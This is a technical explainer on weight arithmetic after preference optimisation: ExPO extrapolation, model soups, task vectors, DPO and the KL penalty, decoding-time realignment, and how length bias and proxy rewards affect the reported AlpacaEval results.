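# Weight extrapolation and model averaging after preference optimisation: ExPO and Rewarded Soups

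## Preference optimisation and arithmetic on model weights

A large language model consists of a fixed architecture and a long list of numbers, its weights. Training changes only the weights. Developers save them at various stages, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Preference optimisation, one of the last stages, trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. The checkpoints from before and after this stage have the same shape, so anyone with both can subtract one from the other, number by number, and use the result to build further models without more training.

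```
θ0 ────────────── ● ─────────────── θ1 ────────────── ●
t = 0             t = 0.5           t = 1             t = 1.5
starting model    interpolation     trained model     extrapolation
```

Suppose a weight is 2.0 before preference training and 2.4 after it. The weight is 2.2 in the model halfway between them, and moving past the trained model by half the original change gives 2.6. Applying the same calculation to every weight gives a complete model that can be run like any other.

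The starting model is θ0, the trained model is θ1, and their weight difference is Δθ = θ1 − θ0. Every model on the line through them has the form θ0 + tΔθ, where t is its position. Interpolation means choosing t between 0 and 1, and extrapolation here mainly means choosing t above 1. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExPO, which extrapolates past a preference-trained model by an amount α = t − 1. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) interpolates between several models, each trained on a different reward, by averaging their weights with non-negative mixing coefficients λ that sum to one.

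### What preference training optimises

The best-known form of preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. RLHF usually has three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, which produces the checkpoint θ0. In the second, this model generates pairs of answers to the same prompt, human labellers pick the better answer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

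The Bradley–Terry model is the common rule for turning a reward model's scores into choices. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y1 to answer y2 as σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where x is the prompt, r(x,y) is the reward for answer y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the reward for y1 is one point higher than the reward for y2, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring y1. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in reward.

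Reinforcement learning that chased the score alone would soon reach strange text on which the reward model is unreliable. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away:

maximise over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the starting model. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's answers in the range where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

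This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work and put to new use:

π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales them. If a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better answer 73% of the probability at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

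Taking logarithms gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Lowering β moves the log-probabilities further in one fixed direction, apart from the normalising term. This resembles raising t on the line between two checkpoints, which is part of why extrapolation is plausible. But the formula describes output distributions, and a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. The formula also describes an ideal optimum, which a few hundred training steps may only approach.

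Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to remove the separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The term with Z depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry rule subtracts one answer's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on labelled pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

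−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the model during training. It keeps the penalty through the ratios to π_ref. People often use "RLHF" loosely for all preference fine-tuning, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one kind, alongside DPO and its descendants. For weight arithmetic, the differences between RLHF and DPO matter less than what they share, since both normally start from θ0, use a penalty to keep the model close to that starting point, and end at some θ1 of the same shape.

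### Why averaging weights could be expected to fail

Averaging the weights of two perfect models can produce a useless one. For example, suppose a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units outputs max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x). With a = 1 and b = −1, it computes the absolute value of x. With a = −1 and b = 1, it still computes the absolute value, because the two units have only swapped weights. Averaging the two sets of weights makes both a and b zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

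Large networks have an enormous number of such rearrangements. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason averaging independently trained networks usually causes a catastrophic loss of performance. The order of the hidden units in each network is arbitrary, so the average mixes unrelated features. Reordering the units can sometimes fix this. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one image classifier to match another's and could then average the two without loss, although they also found a counterexample to the idea that reordering always works.

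Preference-trained models avoid much of this difficulty when they start from the same checkpoint. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much shared training is enough. They trained an image classifier for some steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on examples in different random orders. They tested 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the weights of the two finished networks. Their error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two endpoints. When the barrier is close to zero (in practice, at most two percentage points), the networks have linear mode connectivity.

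When copies started from identical random weights but trained separately from the first step, error along the straight line between their final weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small digit classifier. Error did not rise meaningfully along the line when the copies shared the first 3% of training (for ResNet-20, a small network, on the CIFAR-10 images) or the first 20% (for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet). The random order of later examples still changed the final weights, but the straight line between them no longer crossed a region of high error.

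Fine-tuning is an extreme case of this, because the models share all of pre-training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between two models trained from the same random weights. The shared starting weights therefore have to come from a network that has already learned something. The fine-tuned models' weights were also closer together than those of the models trained from random weights, with a distance of 193 against 815 on a set of photographs, though only 200 against 255 on chest X-rays.

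Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the same test on T5, a language model from Google. Full fine-tuning runs that saw the data in different orders were linearly connected, but small added modules, called adapters, were not when they started from different random values. Increasing model size has not removed the need for a shared training history. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between independently trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 14 million to one billion parameters. The barrier in loss was between 4.6 and 9.9. Even a barrier of 4.6 corresponds to roughly a hundredfold rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A learned realignment of both models' internal coordinates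 reduced the barrier to between 0.18 and 0.86.

This evidence makes it reasonable to average sibling models, though not safe in every case. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives the same caution about arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints. The evidence supports extrapolation less well, because linear mode connectivity describes only the segment between two endpoints. Loss can stay low along that segment and still rise sharply just past either end.

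### From connected models to model soups and task arithmetic

If there is no loss barrier on the line between two fine-tuned models, some point on that line might perform better than either model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) applied this idea in *Model soups* by averaging the weights of many models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, with the same objective but different settings, such as the learning rate. Developers commonly keep only the best of these runs.

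In one experiment, CLIP, a model that links images and text, was fine-tuned 72 times on ImageNet. The best single run classified 80.38% of test images correctly. A uniform soup, the plain average of all the runs, reached 79.97%. A greedy soup goes through the runs from best to worst and keeps each one only if adding it does not lower accuracy on held-out data, and it reached 81.03%. On images that differ in kind from the training set, both soups beat the best run by about three points. A greedy soup of a much larger vision model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The gains on text classification were smaller, from zero to 1.4 points. Barriers appeared between some runs, mainly those with high learning rates. The greedy procedure tends to leave such runs out, which probably explains much of its advantage over the uniform soup.

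Running a soup takes no more compute than running one model, whereas an ensemble runs every model and averages their outputs.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that models share an objective. They defined a task vector as the difference between fine-tuned and pre-trained weights, which is Δθ with a pre-trained starting point, and added, subtracted and rescaled these vectors. Adding the vectors for two image-classification tasks to the pre-trained model produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. With the vectors for all eight tasks added, the best model kept 91.2%.

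Subtraction is a form of extrapolation at negative t, on the other side of the starting model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, and then moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Moving the weights by a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the direction. Training the model directly to do worse on the toxic comments also removed the toxic outputs, but destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

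Two further observations are relevant to extrapolating past a trained model. Task vectors from early in fine-tuning already pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one, which suggests that a short run may find the direction before the weights have moved the full distance. Ilharco and colleagues also chose the size of each step using held-out data, because the method does not determine it in advance. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) later proposed that the arithmetic works because of "weight disentanglement", meaning that separate directions in weight space govern behaviour on separate tasks. It rejects the simplest explanation, that fine-tuned networks behave almost linearly in their weights.

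These experiments used supervised training, with known right answers or fixed text to imitate. ExPO and Rewarded Soups apply similar arithmetic after training on preferences and rewards, where the training score is only a proxy for what users want.

### Trade-offs and how to measure them

With more than one reward, there may be no single best model. For example, four models that summarise news might be marked out of ten for completeness and factual accuracy, with model A scoring (9, 3), B (3, 9), C (7, 7) and D (5, 5). C beats D on both rewards, so nobody who cares only about these two has a reason to use D. A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no available alternative raises one reward without lowering another. The front depends on which models are available, and a better training method could move the whole front towards higher rewards.

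Hypervolume summarises a front as one number. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) gives the standard definition: the size of the region that the set of models dominates, measured from a chosen reference point, so larger is better. With (0, 0) as that point, A and B together cover an area of 45, and adding C raises it to 61. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so smaller is better in their results.

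The least resource-intensive way to evaluate a single model is to average a reward model's scores for its answers to a set of prompts. This average is also the easiest measure to raise without improving the answers, particularly if the same reward model was used in training or to choose t. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge instead. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

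Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by changing only the prompt. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length term to zero. The corrected win rates under the same two prompts were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It adjusts only for length, so other biases, such as a preference for lists, can still affect the result.

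MT-Bench also uses a judge model, which grades answers out of ten. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

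## How ExPO extrapolates past a trained model, and what it assumes

ExPO calculates the weights of a new model, θ2, from two existing checkpoints:

θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0) = θ0 + (1 + α)Δθ

The coefficient α is positive and is the same for every weight. With α = 8, each weight ends up nine times as far from its starting value as it was after training. The calculation takes a few lines of code and needs no gradients or preference data.

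ExPO needs both checkpoints, which limits who can use it. Zheng and colleagues could not test it on the official Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen chat models, because the developers had not released the supervised fine-tuned checkpoints those models were trained from. ExPO also assumes that θ1 was trained from θ0, and it generally failed on pairs of models related in other ways.

### Choosing α

The formula does not determine α, so Zheng and colleagues find it by trial and error. For each candidate value, they build θ2 and have it answer about 1,000 held-out instructions from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with pairs of answers that GPT-4 has labelled. A reward model scores the answers, and they choose the α with the highest average score. The score is only a proxy for answer quality, but this reward model played no part in labelling the data or training the models, so the search is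 less likely to favour the quirks that training has already exploited.

Zheng and colleagues documented their search for α in most detail for zephyr-7b, a chat model with seven billion parameters. They trained versions of it with DPO on different shares of the same preference data. For the version trained on 10% of the data, α = 5 and α = 10 both scored far above θ1, and they settled on 8 after further trials. For the 20% version, α = 2 beat θ1 but α = 4 did worse than θ1, and they settled on 2.5. For the 40% version, the best value was 0.5, and 0.6 already scored below θ1. The fully trained model did best at 0.3. The best α therefore shrinks as training gets longer, and a value that improves one checkpoint can make another worse.

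The search for the 20% version took five trials and about half an hour of GPU time, compared with 2.5 GPU-hours to train that version and 12 to train the full one. For models that other developers had released, Zheng and colleagues tried only five values, from 0.1 to 0.5. Several of these models, including all three sizes of Tülu 2, did best at 0.5, the highest value tried, so their optimum may be higher.

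### Two arguments for extrapolation

Zheng and colleagues have justified the method in two different ways. The first version of their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), starts from an observation about interpolation. Models partway between a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and its preference-trained successor usually earn rewards between those of the two endpoints. Perhaps, then, the trained model is itself partway to something better. The paper assumes that there is a stronger model θs and a number γ between 0 and 1 such that

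θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθs

Solving for θs gives the ExPO formula with α = 1/γ − 1. α is 0.5 when θ1 lies two-thirds of the way to the stronger model, and 8 when it lies one-ninth of the way.

The algebra is correct but proves very little, because some point θs satisfies the equation for any two checkpoints and any γ. The argument was supposed to show that this point is better than θ1, but it only assumes so. The paper makes this assumption more specific by adding two conditions. Training must have stopped short of the best achievable model, and Δθ must point in a direction that improves the model's agreement with human preferences. The second condition is harder to meet, because Δθ contains everything that training changed, including any unwanted behaviour it introduced.

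The later version, which appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025, replaces the assumed model with a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Nobody can measure Ω directly, so a reward model's average score has to stand in for it. For small changes around the starting model,

Ω(θ0 + tΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ0) + t · ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ

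Here ∇Ω(θ0) is the gradient, which lists how quickly Ω changes as each weight changes, and its product with Δθ is the slope of Ω along the line. Setting t = 1 shows that this slope is roughly Ω(θ1) − Ω(θ0), the improvement from training. Setting t = 1 + α then gives

Ω(θ2) ≈ Ω(θ1) + α[Ω(θ1) − Ω(θ0)]

The approximation implies that if preference training improved the model at all, moving the weights further in the same direction will improve it again, in proportion to α. Unlike the first argument, this one does support extrapolation, but it depends on Ω being close to a straight line from t = 0 to t = 1 + α.

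Zheng and colleagues support this with two measurements. First, they compare the sizes of the weight changes made by supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For zephyr-7b, they report a norm of 0.9882 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0357 for DPO, which is about 28 times smaller. These figures appear to describe individual blocks of weights rather than the whole network, so the ratio is more informative than either number alone. Second, they interpolate between θ0 and θ1 and find that the model's reward rises steadily as t goes from 0 to 1.

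### Testing the linear approximation

If Ω were exactly linear, it would rise without limit and the best α would be infinite. The expansion can therefore justify the step's direction but not its length. A search for α is needed because the approximation eventually fails. At the chosen α, reward has roughly stopped rising, so the slope measured between θ0 and θ1 no longer applies.

The published reward scores let us roughly test how accurate the approximation is. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the zephyr-7b starting model scores 3.42. The table compares the score the linear formula predicts for θ2 with the score Zheng and colleagues measured.

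| Preference data used | Reward of θ1 | α | Predicted reward of θ2 | Measured reward of θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.97 | 8 | 8.37 | 6.57 |
| 20% | 4.70 | 2.5 | 7.90 | 6.95 |
| 100% | 6.16 | 0.3 | 6.98 | 6.52 |

The predicted direction is right in all three cases, but the actual gain is only 44% to 70% of the predicted gain. The shortfall is proportionally largest for the fully trained model, even though its α is by far the smallest. So a small α alone does not make the approximation accurate, because accuracy also depends on how far training has already gone.

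Large steps are risky because of the next term in the expansion, ½t² · ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ω at θ0. Between t = 1 and t = 9, the linear term grows ninefold, while this quadratic term grows 81-fold. If the quadratic term is negative, reward peaks and then falls.

The small norm of the DPO change does not show that the curvature is negligible, because the effect of moving a given distance in weight space depends on how sensitive the outputs are in that direction. Training tends to find sensitive directions, while most random ones have very little effect, as in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2. For zephyr-7b, the DPO change raised the reward from 3.42 to 6.16 and the length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 17.3%, so its effect on behaviour was too large for the change to count as small in the sense the approximation requires.

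Evidence from a different kind of training also suggests that small updates are not the explanation. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where most individual weights follow a nearly straight path during training. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the paths stayed about as straight, although accuracy on a mathematics test fell by roughly 30%. They also remark that work such as ExPO makes use of the success of linear operations on weights without asking why they succeed. Their measurements are of how weights change over time, which is a separate matter from how reward changes along the line between two checkpoints.

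The interpolation check also gives only limited support for extrapolation. A steady rise between t = 0 and t = 1 shows that reward is monotonic on that segment, but not that it is linear. For example, a reward equal to sin(πt/2) rises all the way from t = 0 to t = 1 and starts to fall immediately afterwards. Extrapolation depends on the slope at the end of the segment. If reward is still clearly rising as t approaches 1, and if it changes smoothly, it will keep rising for at least a short distance. This supports trying α = 0.1 or 0.3, but gives no reason to expect α = 8 to work. The evidence that α = 8 worked for the 10% model comes entirely from the search.

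### Extrapolation as a weaker KL penalty

The training objective gives a better reason to expect reward to keep rising past t = 1. When training has fully converged, reward minus the KL penalty is flat around θ1, so a small step in any direction changes the reward and the penalty by equal amounts. A small step further along the line from θ0 normally increases the divergence, and therefore the penalty, so the reward must rise too.

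The extra reward comes with weaker protection from the penalty. This trade is worthwhile only if β was too high to begin with or training ended too early. A developer could make the same trade by training again with a smaller β, and the two methods are exactly equivalent when the extrapolation is applied to output distributions.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved it from the closed-form optimum π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Replacing β with β/(1 + α) multiplies the exponent by 1 + α, which is the same as raising exp(r/β) to the power 1 + α. If the trained model π1 is the optimum for β, then exp(r/β) is proportional to π1/π_ref. Substituting this removes the reward from the formula:

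π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π1(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(1+α)

The change in log-probability from the reference model to the trained model is log(π1/π_ref), and the formula multiplies it by 1 + α. The result is the exact optimum for a penalty of β/(1 + α), and computing it requires neither retraining nor access to the reward.

Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a prompt's two possible answers, and training raises the better one to 70%. The odds are then 7 to 3, and extrapolation raises them to the power 1 + α. Suppose also that on another prompt, where both answers are equally good, noise in training shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 52/48.

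| Position t | α | Equivalent penalty | Intended change | Accidental change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | infinite | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 1 | 0 | β | 70 / 30 | 52 / 48 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | β/1.5 | 78 / 22 | 53 / 47 |
| 9 | 8 | β/9 | 99.95 / 0.05 | 67 / 33 |

At α = 0.5 the effect is modest. At α = 8 the model almost never gives the worse answer to the first prompt, but it also has a strong unintended preference on the second. The formula amplifies everything in the log-ratio, without distinguishing what the labellers wanted from what the model learned by accident.

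The theorem also applies to a model that has not converged, such as one trained on 10% of the data, because any trained model is the exact optimum for the reward implied by its own changes, β log(π1/π_ref). Extrapolation optimises that implied reward under a weaker penalty, so its usefulness depends on how closely the implied reward matches what people want.

The example shows a second problem with treating reward as linear in t. If the better answer to the first prompt has a reward of 1 and the worse answer 0, the average reward equals the probability of the better answer, which rises from 0.5 to 0.7 through training. A straight line through those points gives 0.80 at α = 0.5, close to the true 0.78. At α = 8 it gives 2.3, which is impossible because the maximum reward is 1. In the ideal case, the average reward levels off even though the log-odds are linear in t.

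Under the exact formula, the average implied reward never falls as t increases, because its slope with respect to t equals the variance of the implied reward divided by β, which cannot be negative. The declines that Zheng and colleagues found at large α must therefore have other causes. The reward model that scores the answers may differ from the implied reward, or the network with extrapolated weights may not produce the distribution in the formula.

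### Testing the formula on outputs

Liu and colleagues turned their result into a method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which leaves the weights alone and combines the outputs of the two models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If h0 and h1 are the logits of the starting and trained models, DeRa samples the next token from

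softmax[(1 + α)h1 − αh0]

DeRa only approximates the formula for complete answers, because it rescales each token's probability separately, while the exact version would also favour tokens that lead to better continuations. The two agree at t = 0 and t = 1 but can differ at other values of t. DeRa also has to run both models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing DeRa with models retrained at different penalties. In a toy task, a small model received reward only for summaries within a certain range of lengths. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. For both, a weaker penalty raised the reward but lowered the quality of the summaries.

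They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts, with a penalty of β = 0.1, and tested values of t up to 10, equivalent to β = 0.01. A judge model compared the summaries. DeRa's win rates generally tracked those of the retrained models, even for t above 1, and penalties weaker than the original gave better results. When the same kind of model was trained with DPO instead, the best results came from a stronger penalty (t below 1). So the benefit of extrapolating depended on whether the original training had used too strong a penalty.

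Liu and colleagues found more disagreement between DeRa and the retrained models when they measured how often each model gave the human-preferred answer in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the other. The gap widened as t rose. Very large values of t also damaged the text. In a task of turning lists of arguments into prose, t = 2 reduced invented content, but at t = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and produced incoherent fragments.

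In an experiment directly relevant to ExPO, they combined the public zephyr-7b-beta model with its starting checkpoint, varying t from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, once by combining logits and once by combining weights. Combining weights gave worse MT-Bench scores, though it required running only one model instead of two. When they combined logits, no value of t did much better than t = 1, which is zephyr-7b-beta itself. Zheng and colleagues' search is consistent with this, since it chose α = 0.1 for this model, the smallest value they tried.

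### When extrapolating weights matches the formula

ExPO changes weights, and the theorem is about outputs. The two coincide if the logits are a linear function of the weights along the line from θ0 through θ1. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) gives the general form of this approximation, written here for all the weights together:

h(θ0 + tΔθ) ≈ h(θ0) + t · JΔθ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight, evaluated at θ0. At t = 1 the formula gives JΔθ ≈ h1 − h0. At t = 1 + α the logits are therefore h0 + (1 + α)(h1 − h0), which equals (1 + α)h1 − αh0, the DeRa formula. Under this assumption, ExPO produces the same next-token probabilities as DeRa, but with a single model.

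The assumption is weaker than the one in Zheng and colleagues' argument. It requires the logits to be linear, but reward can still level off, as in the two-answer example. The logits also need to be linear only along one direction, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the softmax output. However, the approximation has to hold up to t = 1 + α, which is well beyond the range covered in training if α is large.

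Theory gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to be closer to linear than pre-training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a toy network with three linear layers. After one training step, a linear approximation misses part of the change in the output, and that part is proportional to the square of the error signal (the derivative of the loss with respect to the output). The error signal is large at the start of pre-training but small at the start of fine-tuning, because the model is already nearly right, so in fine-tuning the missed part becomes negligible as the network gets wider. For real language models, the support is empirical. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* notes that the best-known proofs concern infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and a squared loss.

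Other work gives reasons to be cautious about assuming that fine-tuning is close to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several earlier studies did not measure how close it is, and obtains near-linear behaviour by adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The KL penalty in preference training applies to the model's outputs instead, which does not guarantee near-linear behaviour. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* found that ordinary CLIP models were more accurate on individual tasks than versions forced to be linear in their weights, so the non-linear part of fine-tuning was useful.

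Anyone with both checkpoints could test the assumption directly by running θ2 on a set of prompts and comparing its logits with (1 + α)h1 − αh0. The zephyr-7b comparison is less direct because it uses only benchmark scores, but the lower scores for combined weights suggest that the match is imperfect. ExPO is best understood as a low-compute approximation to training with a weaker penalty, and the approximation probably gets worse as α grows.

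### Applying the log-ratio to a different model

Subtracting weights works only for models of the same shape, but a log-ratio can be transferred between models of different sizes. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, used this to train a large model from the changes in a small one. They first apply preference training to the small model. The target for the large model is then

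π_strong,new ∝ π_strong,ref · [π_weak,trained/π_weak,ref]^(1/γ)

This γ is unrelated to the one in the first ExPO argument. It is the ratio of the large model's KL penalty to the small model's, and the exponent 1/γ corresponds to 1 + α in ExPO. At γ = 1 the large model should change as much as the small one did, and γ = 0.1 multiplies the small model's log-ratio by ten. Unlike ExPO, the method requires training. The large model is trained to match the target by minimising the squared difference between γ times its own log-ratio and the small model's log-ratio, averaged over example answers.

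Zhu and colleagues tested several values of γ in a dialogue task. At γ = 1 the large model behaved much like the small one, and values below 1 gave better results. Separately, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to train a 7-billion-parameter one, which raised the larger model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 30.7% to 47.0%. Training the larger model directly with DPO raised it only to 32.1%. The researchers say they cannot explain why the transfer amplifies the effect. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent, because the two methods also differ in their loss function and the source of their training signal.

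DeRa has to run two models, but a single model can instead be trained to reproduce their combined outputs. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained a starting model using an adjustable mixture of its own logits and those of an already aligned model. They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to shorten its answers. The new model used 54.6% fewer tokens with no loss of performance, compared with a 33.9% reduction for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other developers had produced from the same starting model by reinforcement learning.

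## When ExPO improves a model and when it fails

The most detailed evidence for ExPO comes from zephyr-7b, whose α searches the previous section described. Zheng and colleagues trained four models from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, using DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained one for a full pass through the data, or 478 steps, and the others for 10%, 20% and 40% of that. They then extrapolated all four and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0.

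| Share of the 478 steps | Best α | Raw win rate, before → after | Length-controlled win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The 20% run is the paper's main result. After extrapolation, its length-controlled win rate was four points higher than the fully trained model's. Training and the search for α together took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for full training. The search needs only one GPU with 24 GB of memory, while training used eight GPUs with 80 GB each. Extrapolation also raised the fully trained model's win rate by 2.8 points.

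The saving in training depends on stopping at the right point. After extrapolation, the 10% and 40% runs reached win rates of 16.3% and 16.6%, both below the 17.3% of the full run without extrapolation. The reward model scored all three extrapolated short runs above the full run. But the search for α maximises reward, so these scores probably overstate the improvement, and the win rates are the better guide.

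Some of the differences are also small compared with the sampling error. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points if each comparison counts as a simple win or loss. The four-point lead of the extrapolated 20% run over the full run is probably real. The gap between 21.3% and 20.2% could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that a short run with ExPO beats a full run with ExPO.

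A rough calculation suggests that a large α on a short run mostly replaces the training that the developer skipped. If a model moved the same distance at every training step, the 10% run with α = 8 would end up at 0.9 times the distance of the full run, the 20% run at 0.7 times and the 40% run at 0.6 times. Only the extrapolated full run, at 1.3 times the distance, clearly goes further than ordinary training. These figures are only indicative, because real training does not move at a constant rate or in a straight line.

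### What makes a weight difference worth extrapolating

The 40% run started from a better model than the 20% run and still gave a worse result, so its weight difference must have been less suitable. Zheng and colleagues examined this in ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time. They scored these by average reward on the same 1,000 held-out instructions that they used to choose α, so every "best" value is slightly optimistic.

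The first version of the ExPO paper included a run on only 5% of the data. Extrapolation raised its reward from 3.13 to 4.79, while the best rewards for the 10%, 20% and 40% runs were 5.82, 6.08 and 5.80. The paper's explanation is that a very short run includes too few examples to give an accurate direction, while in a longer run the model has begun to learn shortcuts. The most obvious shortcut is length. Preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can imitate the preferred answers partly by writing more. In the 40% model, even a very small α made the answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward.

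To test the effect of data quality directly, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training data by length, so that short training runs learned from pairs strongly biased towards long answers. They compared these with equally short runs on randomly chosen pairs.

| Training steps and data | Reward before | Tokens per answer before | Best α | Reward after | Tokens per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
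| 10%, random | 3.59 | 262 | 8.0 | 5.82 | 541 |
| 10%, length-biased | 4.62 | 770 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20%, random | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| 20%, length-biased | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40%, random | 5.30 | 407 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 594 |
| 40%, length-biased | 4.90 | 671 | none | – | – |

At 10% and 20%, the length-biased models scored higher than the random ones before extrapolation and lower afterwards. At 40%, even extrapolating the length-biased model by α = 0.1 did not improve it. A checkpoint's score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will extrapolate. The biased runs had already gained most of the reward available from longer answers, and moving further in the same direction could only make the answers longer.

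Training harder on the same data had a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues took the 20% run and either raised the learning rate or trained for more epochs (passes through the data). Both changes improved the trained model, as expected if the original run had stopped too early. But neither change alone matched the reward that the default run reached after extrapolation, and both lowered the highest reward that extrapolation could reach. The answers also became long at small values of α, which suggests that part of what the model learned from the extra training was the length shortcut.

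For this model and this amount of data, a short, gentle run followed by a long extrapolation worked better than a more aggressive run, so a developer could not have got the same benefit as ExPO just by choosing a larger learning rate. This may be because early training finds changes that help on most examples, while later or more aggressive training adds changes that fit particular ones. The reward scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

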